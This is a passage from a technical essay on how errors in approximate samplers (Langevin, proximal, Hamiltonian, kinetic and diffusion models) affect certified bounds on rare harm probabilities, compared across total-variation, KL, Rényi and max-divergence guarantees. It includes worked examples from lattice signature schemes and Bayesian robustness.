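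They apply this to BLISS, a signature scheme that samples from a bell curve by flipping biased coins. One version, BLISS-IV, uses about 21,500 flips per signature, with the coins' probabilities stored in a table. Rounding the table entries to b bits changes each probability by a relative error of at most 2⁻ᵇ. They calculate how many bits are enough to lose no more than a factor of two in security.

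| Measure of closeness | Bits per entry | Size of table in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 192 | 4,032 |
| KL | 97 | 2,037 |
| Max-divergence, 2⁴² signatures | 57 | 1,197 |
| Max-divergence, 2⁶⁴ signatures | 79 | 1,659 |

With total variation, the rounding error has to be as small as the attacker's chance of success. The KL bound also adds an error term to that chance, but the KL divergence depends on the square of the rounding error, so it needs roughly half as many bits. With max-divergence, each flip multiplies the attacker's chance by at most 1 + 2⁻ᵇ, so N flips multiply it by at most (1 + 2⁻ᵇ)ᴺ. Keeping this factor below 2 takes slightly more than log₂ N bits, whether the original chance was 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁵⁸.

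The required precision now depends on how many signatures the attacker can collect. Bai and colleagues estimate that collecting 2⁴² from a single processor core would take more than 17 years. But the max-divergence argument doesn't always require the fewest bits. For a version of BLISS with 128-bit security, it requires 79 bits for 2⁶⁴ signatures, while the KL argument requires 65.

Prest, in *Sharper Bounds in Lattice-Based Cryptography using the Rényi Divergence*, gets a tighter bound by using a finite order. If the deployed and ideal probabilities differ by a relative error of at most δ everywhere, the max-divergence is about δ, but the Rényi divergence of order α is only about αδ²/2. The error is squared because both distributions sum to one, so the first-order errors cancel in the average.

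Over many draws, Rényi divergence can give a much tighter bound than max-divergence. With δ = 2⁻³⁷ and 2⁶⁴ draws, the max-divergences add up to about 2²⁷, which gives a useless bound, while the Rényi divergences of order 512 add up to only ¼. By probability preservation, a forgery with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶ under the ideal distribution then has less than twice that probability under the deployed one.

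Prest applies this to an existing sampler that uses 64 bits of precision. Its designers had claimed about 100 bits of security, and he raises the claim to 256 bits, even with 2⁹⁴ queries, without changing the sampler or analyzing its internals. For another sampler, the precision needed for 256-bit security falls from about 150 bits to 61. Reducing precision matters because extra precision is slow. PQShield's *Falcon without floating-point* estimates that even emulating ordinary floating-point arithmetic with integers, without leaking secrets through timing, takes about 20 times as long as using the hardware.

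Falcon, which the US standards agency NIST selected for standardisation in 2022, is the most prominent scheme to rely on this kind of argument. Its designers chose the parameters using Rényi divergence to keep signatures short, but Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting the Concrete Security of Falcon-type Signatures* that for a long time Falcon had no formal proof with concrete parameters. Gajland, Janneck and Kiltz (2024) found in *A Closer Look at Falcon* that the standard proof breaks down because it involves statistical distances as large as 2⁻³⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. Additive errors of this size add up to 1 after 17 billion draws, and the design allows for 2⁶⁴ signatures.

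Gajland and colleagues rebuilt the proof with Rényi divergence for a slightly modified scheme, which chooses fresh randomness each time the signing algorithm retries. For the smaller version, whose target was 120 bits of security, they prove 100 bits against forging a signature on a new message, or 118 if the number of signatures is limited to 2⁵⁷. The larger version reaches its target of 256. These figures leave out a loss of about 2⁹⁶ that they regard as an artefact of the proof technique. For the larger version, the proof would lose 60 bits of security with the Rényi order that Falcon's designers recommended, but loses only 16 with a better choice.

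*Quantum Oracle Distribution Switching and Applications to Falcon and Ring Signatures* proves that the multiplicative bound has no counterpart when an attacker can query a random function on a quantum superposition of inputs. In the paper's counterexample, an event has constant probability under one distribution and exponentially small probability under the other, even though the two distributions stay fixed. The paper still obtains a proof for Falcon by replacing only the values used in signing.

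Only some of these techniques carry over to harm probabilities. Rounding with a small relative error bounds the density ratio on both sides, so it is safe in either direction. But Bai and colleagues also save computation by cutting off the tails of a normal distribution. If we cut a standard normal at 4.75 on both sides and rescale the rest, the density rises by only two parts in a million, so the sampler-first max-divergence is 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is harmless for a signature scheme. However, every target-first Rényi divergence of order 1 or above is infinite, and if harm means exceeding 4.75, the reported probability of harm falls from one in a million to zero.

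## Conditioning on rare evidence and repeating decisions

A safety check needs the probability of harm given what the system has observed so far, recomputed before every action. Conditioning on observations and repeating the decision can each greatly enlarge a small additive error. A bound on the density ratio controls the error better in both cases, although for conditioning the ratio must be bounded both above and below.

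### Dividing by the probability of the evidence

Let B be the evidence, such as a warning from a sensor. The probability of harm given B is

π(A | B) = π(A and B) / π(B).

A total-variation bound of ε allows an error of up to ε in the numerator, and dividing by a small π(B) magnifies it. The result is

|π(A | B) − μ(A | B)| ≤ ε / max(π(B), μ(B)).

To prove this, suppose that μ(B) is at least π(B); otherwise, swap the two distributions. For any point x in B,

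μ(x)/μ(B) − π(x)/π(B) ≤ (μ(x) − π(x)) / μ(B),

because replacing π(B) with the larger μ(B) means subtracting less. Now integrate over the part of B where the left side is positive. The left side becomes the total-variation distance between the two conditional distributions, and the right side is at most ε/μ(B).

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the sampler's probability of harm given B is 10⁻⁶. If B has probability 0.1 under both distributions, the true probability of harm given B can be as high as 0.1, because the target may put an extra 0.01 of probability on the harmful part of B. If B has probability 0.001, all or none of B could be harmful under the target, so the bound allows any value from 0 to 1. The same is true whenever the sampler gives the evidence a probability below ε. Certifying that the conditional probability is around 10⁻⁶ would require an ε of about 10⁻⁷ in the first case and 10⁻⁹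 in the second.

In the two-peak example, the sampler misses a peak at 10 that holds 1% of the mass, and harm means a value above 7. Suppose a sensor shows the value is above 3. Given this reading, the sampler's probability of harm is about one in a billion, but the true probability is 88%, because most values above 3 come from the missing peak.

Evidence this misleading can't occur often, because the total-variation distance between the conditional distributions, averaged over observations drawn from the target, is at most 2ε. But a bound on the average doesn't guarantee an accurate conditional distribution given B, which is what someone who has observed B needs.

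This magnification occurs only if we approximate the distribution before conditioning on the evidence. A sampler that targets π(· | B) directly has a guarantee for that distribution, so we don't have to divide the error by the probability of B. But many systems save computation by updating an earlier approximate posterior with new data. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, warn that even strong total-variation convergence of a Markov chain sampler would not ensure stable predictions in such a scheme.

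### Informative data

Most data make some theories less plausible without ruling them out. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves that if two priors are within ε in total variation, their posteriors are within 2ε/Z. Here Z is the average likelihood under the prior, with the likelihood scaled so that it never exceeds 1. (The argument above also works for likelihoods and shows that the 2 is unnecessary.)

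If we scale the likelihood so that its highest value is 1, Z measures how much the data narrow down the theories, not how improbable the data are. Any particular sequence of thirty flips of an irrelevant coin has a probability of about 10⁻⁹, but every theory gives it the same probability, so Z is 1 and the error doesn't grow. If instead we measure a quantity that has a standard normal prior, using an instrument with a standard error of 0.01, Z is about 0.01 for a reading near 0. With three such quantities, Z is about 10⁻⁶, so an initial error of one in a million could make the posterior worthless.

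Sprungk explains why this sensitivity is natural with an example that removes a tiny ball around the true parameter from the prior, changing the prior by less than ε in total variation. As data accumulate, the correct posterior concentrates inside the ball and the posterior from the altered prior concentrates outside it, so the distance between them approaches 1. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, add lower bounds that also divide by Z, and conclude that sensitivity must generally increase as Z falls. However, their total-variation bound for two priors with the same Z has the lowest value of the likelihood in its numerator, and that value cannot exceed Z. That bound alone therefore never shows an error growing, so Sprungk's construction is better evidence that errors can grow.

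Data can also shrink the error. Suppose the sampler misses a part of the target with mass ε, and its posterior probability of harm is 0. An exact formula that Sprungk quotes for this kind of contamination then gives

highest posterior probability of harm = εL / ((1 − ε)Z + εL),

where L is the highest likelihood of any harmful theory. With ε = 0.01 and L = 1, this is 0.09 for Z = 0.1 and 0.91 for Z = 0.001. But if every harmful theory fits the data at least a million times worse than the best theory, L is at most 10⁻⁶, and for Z = 0.1 the result is only 10⁻⁷.

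### Density ratios under conditioning

Suppose instead that the density ratio π(x)/μ(x) lies between e^(−η) and e^η everywhere. Then π(A and B) is at most e^η · μ(A and B), and π(B) is at least e^(−η) · μ(B). Dividing gives

π(A | B) ≤ e^(2η) · μ(A | B),

and the same argument gives a lower bound with e^(−2η). For η = 0.01, the relative error is about 2%, however rare B is.

More evidence doesn't make the bound worse. Updating multiplies both densities by the same likelihood and rescales each, which changes their ratio by the same factor everywhere. The gap between the logarithms of the largest and smallest ratios therefore stays the same, as long as the data don't rule out any theory. Smith and Rigat (2008), in *Isoseparation and Robustness in Finite Parameter Bayesian Inference*, call this the isoseparation property. The gap starts at no more than 2η, and the ratio can't be above 1 everywhere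 or below 1 everywhere because both distributions have a total mass of one, so the ratio always stays between e^(−2η) and e^(2η).

A target-first max-divergence of η bounds the ratio π/μ only from above. This limits π(A and B), but π(B) may be much smaller than μ(B), so the probability of A given B can be much larger under π than under μ. Suppose A is a harmful event, μ(B) is 0.001 and μ(A and B) is 10⁻⁹. If π matches μ on the harmful part of B but has the probability of the harmless part spread evenly outside B, the density outside B rises by only about 0.1%. Harm is then certain given B under π, although the probability that B and harm both occur is still 10⁻⁹.

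The table gives the highest true probability of harm given B when the sampler's is 10⁻⁶ and each guarantee has the value 0.01.

| Guarantee | μ(B) = 0.1 | μ(B) = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.10 | 1 |
| Sampler-first max-divergence | 0.091 | 0.91 |
| Target-first max-divergence | 1.11 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Ratio bounded on both sides | 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ |

Finite-order Rényi divergences also have to be small in both directions, and even then the certified bound gets slowly weaker as the evidence gets rarer. If both divergences of order 10 are at most 0.01, probability preservation and its reverse bound the conditional probability by 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ when μ(B) is 0.001, and by 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ when μ(B) is 10⁻⁶.

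### Neighbourhoods of priors

Robust Bayesian statisticians replace a single prior with a set of priors and look at the resulting range of posteriors. Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, use a density-ratio class, which contains every density that can be rescaled to lie between a lower and an upper function. If the two functions are e^(−η)μ and e^η μ, the highest odds of an event under any density in the class are e^(2η) times its odds under μ.

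Updating every member of such a class on the same data produces another density-ratio class, whose limits are the old ones multiplied by the likelihood. Integrating out some of the unknowns also produces a density-ratio class. Wasserman proved in *Invariance Properties of Density Ratio Priors* (1992) that no other kind of neighbourhood has both properties, so a standard of accuracy that keeps its form under both operations must use density ratios.

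The standard is hard to meet, since the ratio of two bell curves with even slightly different centres is unbounded. Smith and Rigat avoid this problem by measuring the gap only within a small region where the posterior concentrates. For bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres 0.1 apart, the gap over an interval of width 0.2 is 0.02. Under suitable conditions on the tails, they can bound the total-variation distance between the posteriors. This works well for theories inside the region, but a rare harm may depend on theories outside it, where the local gap gives no guarantee about relative error.

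### Bayesian brittleness

Owhadi and colleagues show how badly conditioning can fail when the likelihoods are also slightly wrong. They start with a model in which each theory gives a distribution over data, and let each distribution change by a small total-variation or Lévy–Prokhorov distance. Under a weak condition, if the measurements are fine enough, the posterior estimate of any quantity can then fall anywhere in the range possible under the prior, however many data points there are. They call this brittleness.

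One of their examples estimates the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single observation near ½. The original model gives an estimate of ½. The altered model multiplies the density by 10⁻⁹ in a narrow gap around the observation, except under theories that put nearly all their mass close to 1. Narrowing the gap can make the total-variation distance between the two models as small as we like. But only the exempt theories now explain the observation reasonably well, so the estimate jumps to nearly 1.

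It is tempting to dismiss this as contrived, because the gap sits exactly where the observation fell. Owhadi and colleagues respond that worst cases in Bayesian sensitivity analysis always depend on the data, and that the instability gets worse with more data. In another example, they estimate the probability that a variable between 0 and 1 exceeds ¾, knowing only that its expected mean is ⅜. Before any data, the highest possible estimate is ½. If the model fixes the probability of each data point to within a factor of γ, the highest estimate after n very precise measurements is

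1 / (1 + γ^(−2n)).

For γ = 1.01, this is 0.88 after 100 measurements and 0.99995 after 500. The formula agrees with the rule for density ratios, in which n errors of a factor γ multiply to γⁿ and conditioning doubles the exponent. The relative error therefore has to be small for the whole data set, and 1% per observation isn't small enough.

Sprungk replies that brittleness depends on how we measure the size of a change. Owhadi and colleagues compare distributions over all the data that might have arrived, so two likelihoods can count as close even if they differ greatly on the data that did arrive. If we instead measure the difference between the log-likelihoods of the actual data, averaged over the prior, the posteriors differ in total variation by at most that average divided by Z. Evans, reviewing a related paper by Owhadi and Scovel, likewise notes that the effect depends on the class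 of priors and the measure of robustness. Wasserman considered the challenge unanswered in *Wasserman on Wasserman* (2013), six years before Sprungk's paper.

The reply is convincing for a sampler that can calculate each theory's likelihood for the actual data. It is less convincing for a neural network trained on simulated data to produce a posterior for any observation, the kind of method Wang and colleagues build on. Such a network can be accurate on average over simulated data and still have a large error for one unusual observation.

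### A million decisions

Suppose a system makes a million decisions, and the sampler gives each a harm probability of 10⁻⁹. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. If the sampler were exact, the probability of any harm would be at most 0.001. With an approximate sampler, we have to add up the certificates instead:

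| Guarantee for each decision | Highest p per decision | Sum over a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 100 |
| Target-first KL, 0.01 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 790 |
| Target-first Rényi of order 2, 0.01 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 |
| Target-first Rényi of order 10, 0.01 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0063 |
| Target-first max-divergence, 0.01 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00101 |

A sum above 1 gives no information about the probability of at least one harm. The total-variation sum reaches 1 after about 10,000 decisions, and keeping it to 0.002 over all one million decisions would require an error of 10⁻⁹ per decision.

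The union bound isn't the cause of this, because a total-variation error of 10⁻⁴ per decision is compatible with near-certain harm over a million decisions. If each decision has a harm probability of 10⁻⁴ and the decisions are independent, the chance of no harm is about e⁻¹⁰⁰. The same error bound also allows a case where the whole error comes from one overlooked theory with probability 10⁻⁴, under which every decision causes harm. The chance of any harm is then only 10⁻⁴, although the expected number of harms is still 100.

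When later decisions depend on earlier outcomes, each guarantee has to hold for every possible history. We can then average over the histories and add up the results as before.

Max-divergence adds up over independent decisions. For the whole sequence it can reach 10,000, which allows some events to be e^10,000 times as likely under the target as under the sampler. Max-divergence still works well here because whether a given decision causes harm depends on that decision alone, so the union bound uses each decision's guarantee once and never multiplies the ratios.

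The enormous factor matters for harms that build up over many decisions. Suppose each of a million independent decisions releases a little pollutant with probability 0.5 under the sampler and 0.505 under the target, so the max-divergence per decision is just under 0.01. If harm occurs when there are more than 502,500 releases, its probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ under the sampler, but it is almost certain under the target. No single decision causes the harm, so the union bound doesn't apply, and a certificate would need a guarantee for the joint distribution of the whole sequence.

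## Samplers with Rényi guarantees

A Rényi bound of finite order is weaker than a bound on the density ratio, but it is enough to certify a small harm probability. Theorists have proved such bounds for several practical samplers. Most of the theorems are sampler-first, so they bound p from below. For some samplers the same reasoning also gives target-first bounds, and for diffusion models the published theorem is target-first. Each theorem makes assumptions about the target's shape, which largely determine whether the sampler would find a missing peak.

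### Poincaré and log-Sobolev inequalities

Write the target density as π(x) = e^(−f(x))/Z. The Langevin diffusion, dX = −∇f(X) dt + √2 dW, has π as its stationary distribution, and two inequalities determine how fast it gets there. The Poincaré inequality with constant K says that, for every smooth function g,

Var_π(g) ≤ K · E_π|∇g|².

In words, a quantity that changes slowly from place to place cannot vary much overall. The log-Sobolev inequality is stronger and replaces the variance with an entropy:

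E_π[g² ln g²] − E_π[g²] · ln E_π[g²] ≤ 2K · E_π|∇g|².

For a standard normal target, K is 1 in both inequalities, whatever the dimension. For the two-peak target, with 1% of its mass around 10, K is roughly 25,000. K is this large because a function g can be 0 around the large peak and 1 around the small one, rising only in the valley between them. The variance of g is about 0.0099, but its slope is nonzero only where the target has almost no mass. If the peaks were 20 apart instead of 10, K would be about 2 × 10²⁰.

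The diffusion reduces KL(μ_t‖π) at a rate of E_{μ_t}|∇ln(μ_t/π)|². The log-Sobolev inequality with g² = μ_t/π shows that this rate is at least 2/K times the divergence, so the divergence falls at least as fast as e^(−2t/K). Under the Poincaré inequality, the chi-squared divergence falls at the same rate. Both divergences take the sampler's distribution μ_t as their first argument.

The log-Sobolev inequality also controls the target-first divergence. Apply it to g = (μ_t/π)^((1−α)/2). The slope term is then proportional to the rate at which D_α(π‖μ_t) falls over time, and the entropy term to the rate at which it rises with α. Putting the two together gives

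∂D_α/∂t ≤ −(2α/K) · ∂D_α/∂α.

The divergence therefore cannot increase while the order grows like e^(2t/K), which means that

D_α(π‖μ_t) ≤ D_β(π‖μ₀), where β = α · e^(−2t/K).

Once β is below 1, the right-hand side is at most β/(1 − β) times KL(μ₀‖π), because swapping the arguments of a Rényi divergence of order below 1 changes it by a known factor. For example, if KL(μ₀‖π) is 100, the target-first divergence of order 10 is below 0.5 after a time of 3.8K. If the sampler then gives an event probability 10⁻⁸, the event's probability under the target is at most about 10⁻⁷. The time required is 3.8 units for a standard normal target and at least 95,000 for the two-peak target.

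### The Langevin algorithm

A computer cannot run the diffusion exactly. The Langevin algorithm approximates it with steps of size η:

x_(k+1) = x_k − η∇f(x_k) + √(2η) · ξ_k,

where each ξ_k is a fresh standard normal draw. The algorithm moves downhill on f and adds noise, without needing Z.

Kook and Vempala (2025) summarise the history in *Zeroth-order Logconcave Sampling*. In work that first appeared in 2019, Vempala and Wibisono extended the diffusion's convergence to Rényi divergences and proved that the algorithm converges in KL divergence under a log-Sobolev inequality. Chewi and colleagues then proved that the algorithm converges in Rényi divergence under either a log-Sobolev or a Poincaré inequality, provided that the gradient of f doesn't change too abruptly. The number of steps is polynomial in the Rényi order, the dimension and the inverse of the accuracy. It also depends on the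 logarithm of the initial divergence under a log-Sobolev inequality, and on the initial divergence itself under a Poincaré inequality.

These results combine two errors. The first is the bias: for a fixed η, the algorithm converges to a stationary distribution π_η that differs from π, however long it runs. The second is the remaining distance to π_η after a finite number of steps. In *Resolving the Mixing Time of the Langevin Algorithm to its Stationary Distribution*, Altschuler and Talwar (2022) study the second error separately. If f is convex and the algorithm stays within a set of diameter R, it needs about R²/η steps to get close to π_η, which is how long a random walk with the same noise would take to cross the set. For a Rényi divergence of order α and accuracy ε, the number of steps is proportional to (R²/η)(α + ln(1/ε)).

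We can bound the Rényi divergence by comparing two runs of the algorithm that start at most R apart. With a suitable step size η, a gradient step on a convex f never moves two points further apart, so the runs stay within R of each other. To make them meet after n steps, we can shift one of them by R/n at each step and use the noise to mask the shift. Shifting a Gaussian with variance 2η by s gives a Rényi divergence of order α equal to αs²/(4η), so the total is at most αR²/(4ηn). With R = 10, η = 0.01 and α = 10, this is 0.5 after 50,000 steps. The argument is symmetric in the two runs, so if one of them starts from π_η, it bounds the divergence in both directions.

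The bias is harder to handle. For a standard normal target, the update is x_(k+1) = (1 − η)x_k + √(2η) · ξ_k, and the stationary variance is 1/(1 − η/2). With η = 0.1, it is 1/0.95 ≈ 1.053. The target exceeds 8 with probability 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, while π_η does so with probability 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, about five times as much. An overestimate is safe for a harm check. In fact, the target's density is never more than 1.026 times that of π_η, so p ≤ 1.026q for every event. (With 100 independent coordinates, the factor is 13.)

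Bou-Rabee and colleagues quote a formula for when the Rényi divergence between two bell curves is infinite. For the same pair in the sampler-first direction, the divergence is infinite from order 20 upwards. A sampler-first theorem would therefore have to exclude those orders, although the sampler is nearly ideal for certifying that a harm is rare.

The bias can also make tail probabilities too low. If we evaluate the gradient at the new point instead of the old one, a standard way to make such schemes more stable, the stationary variance is 1/(1 + η/2) ≈ 0.952, and the probability of exceeding 8 is about a fifth of its true value. For a complicated target, we wouldn't know in advance which kind of error to expect, and Altschuler and Talwar point out that we generally can't estimate the error afterwards from a sample.

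### The proximal sampler

The proximal sampler avoids the bias by alternating between two random steps:

1. From the current point x, draw y from a bell curve centred at x with variance h in every direction.
2. From y, draw the new x from the density proportional to π(x) · exp(−|x − y|²/(2h)).

The two steps sample from the two conditional distributions of a joint distribution whose x-part is π, so π is exactly stationary. For small h, the second step is easier than the original problem because the bell-curve factor dominates and the density has a single peak. If the slope of ∇f is at most L in every direction and h is about 1/(Ld), where d is the dimension, this step can be done by rejection sampling, which proposes points from a simpler distribution and keeps a suitable fraction of them. It needs only a few attempts on average.

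Chen and colleagues (2022) proved how fast it converges. As Kook and Vempala report, once the sampler-first divergence of order α is below 1, step 1 divides it by at least (1 + h/K)^(1/α) under a Poincaré inequality. Step 2 has a similar effect under suitable regularity conditions, so after k rounds

D_α(μ_k‖π) ≤ D_α(μ₀‖π) / (1 + h/K)^(2k/α).

The exponent shrinks as α grows. In the limit of infinite order it is zero, so for max-divergence the formula shows no progress after any number of rounds. (On bounded sets, a different argument does give a max-divergence bound.)

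Kook and Vempala improve the dependence on the order using hypercontractivity. Under a log-Sobolev inequality, each round multiplies α − 1 by 1 + h/K without increasing the divergence. We can therefore reduce the divergence at order 2, where progress is fast, and then raise the order. The table shows the number of rounds needed to reduce the divergence from 1 to 0.01 when K = 1 and h = 0.01, values that suit a standard normal target in 100 dimensions.

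| Order | Rounds from the contraction formula | Rounds with hypercontractivity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 463 | 463 |
| 10 | 2,315 | 684 |
| 100 | 23,141 | 925 |
| 1,000,000 | 231 million | 1,852 |

The cost now grows only with the logarithm of the order, although an infinite order remains out of reach.

These results are sampler-first, but the target-first argument for the diffusion also applies to step 1. Each round multiplies the order by 1 + h/K without increasing D(π‖μ), and step 2 preserves this bound by the data-processing inequality. With KL(μ₀‖π) = 100 and the values above, the target-first divergence of order 10 is below 0.5 after about 765 rounds. So if the target satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with a known, moderate constant, and step 2 is exact, we can use the proximal sampler to certify a small harm probability. But a posterior over theories of the world probably has many separate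 peaks, which could make the constant extremely large.

### Sampling without gradients

Kook and Vempala mainly study a harder setting, in which the sampler can calculate f at any point but not its gradient. Many Bayesian models are like this, because a program that calculates how well a theory fits the data may not be differentiable. Kook and Vempala assume that the target is log-concave, which guarantees a Poincaré inequality.

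The second proximal step needs a different method when gradients are unavailable. Kook and Vempala add a coordinate t and sample from a density proportional to e^(−dt) on the set where f(x) ≤ dt. The x-coordinate of a sample then has exactly the target distribution. The set is convex because f is, and the density on it is simple, so step 2 can draw from a Gaussian until a point lands in the set. If this takes too many attempts, the algorithm restarts from the beginning, which happens with probability at most 1/50.

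Given a good start, the number of evaluations grows roughly like αd²Λ · ln³(1/ε), where Λ is the larger of 1 and the target's largest variance in any direction. The start and the output satisfy sampler-first bounds of the same order. Earlier comparable methods needed a start with bounded max-divergence, or guaranteed less about the output than they required of the start.

The algorithm finds a good starting point by moving through a sequence of increasingly wide distributions that ends near the target. Earlier analyses of this approach could not maintain a Rényi guarantee through the whole sequence. Each stage starts from an approximate sample of the previous distribution, and Rényi divergence satisfies only a weak triangle inequality, which bounds the divergence of order α in terms of divergences of orders 2α − 1 and 2α. Over about √d stages, the required order would grow by a factor of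 about 2^√d. Most researchers therefore settled for guarantees in total variation, where the errors add. Hypercontractivity solves the problem by raising the order again within each stage.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the current point a random velocity from a standard normal distribution and lets it move like a particle on a landscape of height f. The version that Bou-Rabee and colleagues study simulates this motion with small steps of size h:

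x′ = x + hv − (h²/2)∇f(x),

v′ = v − (h/2)(∇f(x) + ∇f(x′)).

Unadjusted Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates motion for a time T, then keeps the position and draws a new velocity. For a standard normal target, its stationary variance with step size h is 1/(1 − h²/4) instead of 1. With h = 0.1, the probability of exceeding 8 is about 8% too high. The Langevin algorithm would need a step size of η = 0.005 for the same accuracy.

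The proof uses one random velocity to turn a Wasserstein bound into a KL or Rényi bound. Suppose two particles start at nearby points x and y. For each velocity of the first, the second has a velocity that takes it to the same endpoint, and the two velocities differ by at most 3|x − y|/(2T). Both velocities have the same Gaussian distribution, and a slight change to a Gaussian has little effect on its density, so the endpoints have similar distributions.

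For two distributions μ and ν, this gives

KL after one step ≤ (9/(4T²) + 20dM²T⁴) · W₂(μ, ν)²,

where M limits the third derivatives of f. Two point masses 10⁻⁹ apart have an infinite KL divergence, but for a normal target and T = 0.2, their divergence after one step is at most 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. For Rényi divergences, the proof needs closeness in the Orlicz–Wasserstein distance, which penalises long moves exponentially.

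Either distribution can come first in these inequalities, so convergence to the biased stationary distribution holds in both directions, but the bound on the bias is sampler-first only. The next table shows how the number of gradient evaluations needed for a sampler-first divergence of ε grows when the target is strongly log-concave, meaning that its f curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The last column omits constants and logarithms. *Faster high-accuracy log-concave sampling via algorithmic warm starts* provides the figures for the underdamped Langevin algorithm, which simulates a particle with friction and noise in discrete time steps.

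| Sampler | Divergence | Growth in cost | d = 100, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin | KL or Rényi | d/ε | 10,000 |
| Hamiltonian | KL | d^(3/4)/ε^(1/4) | 100 |
| Hamiltonian | Rényi | d^(3/2)/ε | 100,000 |
| Hamiltonian with a final Langevin step | Rényi | d^(3/4)/ε^(3/4) | 1,000 |
| Underdamped Langevin | Rényi | √(d/ε) | 100 |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has a much worse guarantee for Rényi divergence because of the proof technique. The accurate estimate of the discretisation error includes the square of the velocity, and a Rényi bound requires the average of the exponential of the squared error. For a normally distributed velocity, the average of exp(λ|v|⁴) is infinite for any λ > 0. Bou-Rabee and colleagues therefore use a cruder estimate that grows only linearly with the velocity. A final Langevin step recovers much of the loss, because only the last step has to turn Wasserstein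 closeness into Rényi closeness.

### Kinetic samplers

In *Rényi Mixing Bounds for Kinetic Samplers via L^2 Hypocoercivity*, Lu and Luo (2026) analyse three continuous-time samplers that give the particle a velocity as well as a position. In underdamped Langevin dynamics, friction and noise change the velocity gradually. In the bouncy particle sampler, the particle travels in a straight line and occasionally bounces off the slope of f. In the Zigzag sampler, the particle reverses one coordinate of its velocity at a time. The last two samplers also redraw the whole velocity occasionally. Both can be simulated exactly, so they need not have discretisation bias.

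The theorem covers sampler-first divergence of order 2, assuming a log-Sobolev inequality and a lower bound, possibly negative, on the curvature of f. For the Zigzag sampler, it also requires an upper bound. If the initial divergence is at most R, the time to reach a fixed accuracy grows like √(R ln R). Earlier results showed that the chi-squared divergence falls exponentially from about e^R, which implied a time proportional to R. In 100 dimensions, if the curvature of f varies by a factor of at most 10, a standard narrow start has R of at most about 115, for which √(R ln R) is about 23.

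For the bouncy and Zigzag samplers, the growth rate can't be improved in general. Even for a one-dimensional normal target, for some starts the divergence stays above ½ for a time proportional to √(R ln R), however often the sampler redraws the velocity. Bounces don't change the particle's speed, so an unsuitable initial speed persists when redraws are infrequent. Redrawing often slows the particle's return from a distant start. Lu and Luo report that Li and Lu have a stronger result for underdamped Langevin dynamics. It covers every order above 1 when f is convex, with a time that grows only logarithmically with the initial divergence.

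### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns data into approximately standard normal noise. Reversing it requires the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data at each noise level, and a neural network learns to approximate it.

Liu and colleagues bound D_α(π‖μ), the target-first divergence, for every finite order above 1. They assume the target is sub-Gaussian and the score at every noise level is L-Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most L per unit of distance. Up to a constant factor, the bound is the sum of three terms and a smaller remainder.

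The mixing error arises because the model starts from a standard normal distribution instead of the final noisy data. With running time T, it is

exp(−2T/(2α − 1)) · D_(2α−1)(π‖N(0, I)).

Holding the score fixed during each step causes a discretisation error of approximately (α²/(α − 1)) · L²TdΔ, where Δ is the maximum step size.

The score error depends on e², the squared error of the network's score averaged along a path of the exact backward process:

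(1/(α − 1)) · ln E[exp(8(2α − 1)(4α − 1) · T · e²)].

The exponential appears because a Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio between a path's probabilities under the true and learned scores. That ratio is an exponential of the error accumulated along the path. Bounds on KL divergence contain only the average of e² itself.

If the score is accurate enough, the number of steps needed for a Rényi divergence of ε at order α grows roughly like α³L²d/ε. Liu and colleagues present the factor α³ as the extra steps required for a stronger guarantee. For certifying a rare harm, however, the Rényi bound may need far fewer steps than a KL bound, because a fairly large Rényi divergence suffices. Suppose the reported probability is 10⁻⁸ and we want to certify that the true probability is at most 10⁻⁷. A Rényi divergence of 0.5 at order 10 is enough, while the KL divergence would have to be about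 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the KL bound takes about 3,000 times as many steps.

The assumptions also allow several peaks, because sub-Gaussianity limits the tails but does not restrict the valleys between peaks. The theorem therefore applies to the two-peak target without the factor of 25,000. For order 10, the divergence in the mixing error is about 945, and a running time of 72 brings the mixing error below 0.5. The difficulty is now in estimating the score, since the network has to learn that the small peak exists.

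### Checking a trained network

With α = 10 and T = 72, the coefficient of e² in the exponent is about 427,000. Suppose the squared error is 10⁻⁴ on one path in a million and zero on all the others. The average squared error is then only 10⁻¹⁰, but the score term is 3.2. If the squared error on those rare paths is 1, the term is about 47,000. A network can therefore have a tiny average error and still have no useful guarantee about rare outcomes.

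Controlling a higher moment of the error might not be enough either. Liu and colleagues point to a result showing that when the Langevin algorithm uses an approximate score, a small average of the error's p-th power, for any fixed p, doesn't guarantee convergence even in total variation.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it can fail badly even when the divergence is small. Suppose the target is standard normal and the learned score is 1% too steep everywhere. The score term is then infinite at order 10. But the model's output is normal with variance 0.98, and its target-first divergence at the same order is about 0.001.

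It is hard to see how anyone could verify the condition for a trained network. The usual training loss equals the average squared score error plus an unknown constant, so we can't compute even the average error from it. A test on a million new paths would include, on average, one path from a region with probability 10⁻⁶, and we still wouldn't know the true score along that path.

If the error were bounded at every possible input, we would not need to sample rare paths. In the example above, an error of at most 0.003 everywhere would keep the score term below 0.5. Checking this bound requires calculating the true score. If we have a formula for f, the score without noise is −∇f. At any other noise level, the score is an average over the clean outcomes that could have produced the noisy one, and calculating that average is itself a sampling problem. The theorem also leaves its overall constant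 unspecified, so even a verified score would not yet give a numerical certificate.

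## Samplers with max-divergence guarantees

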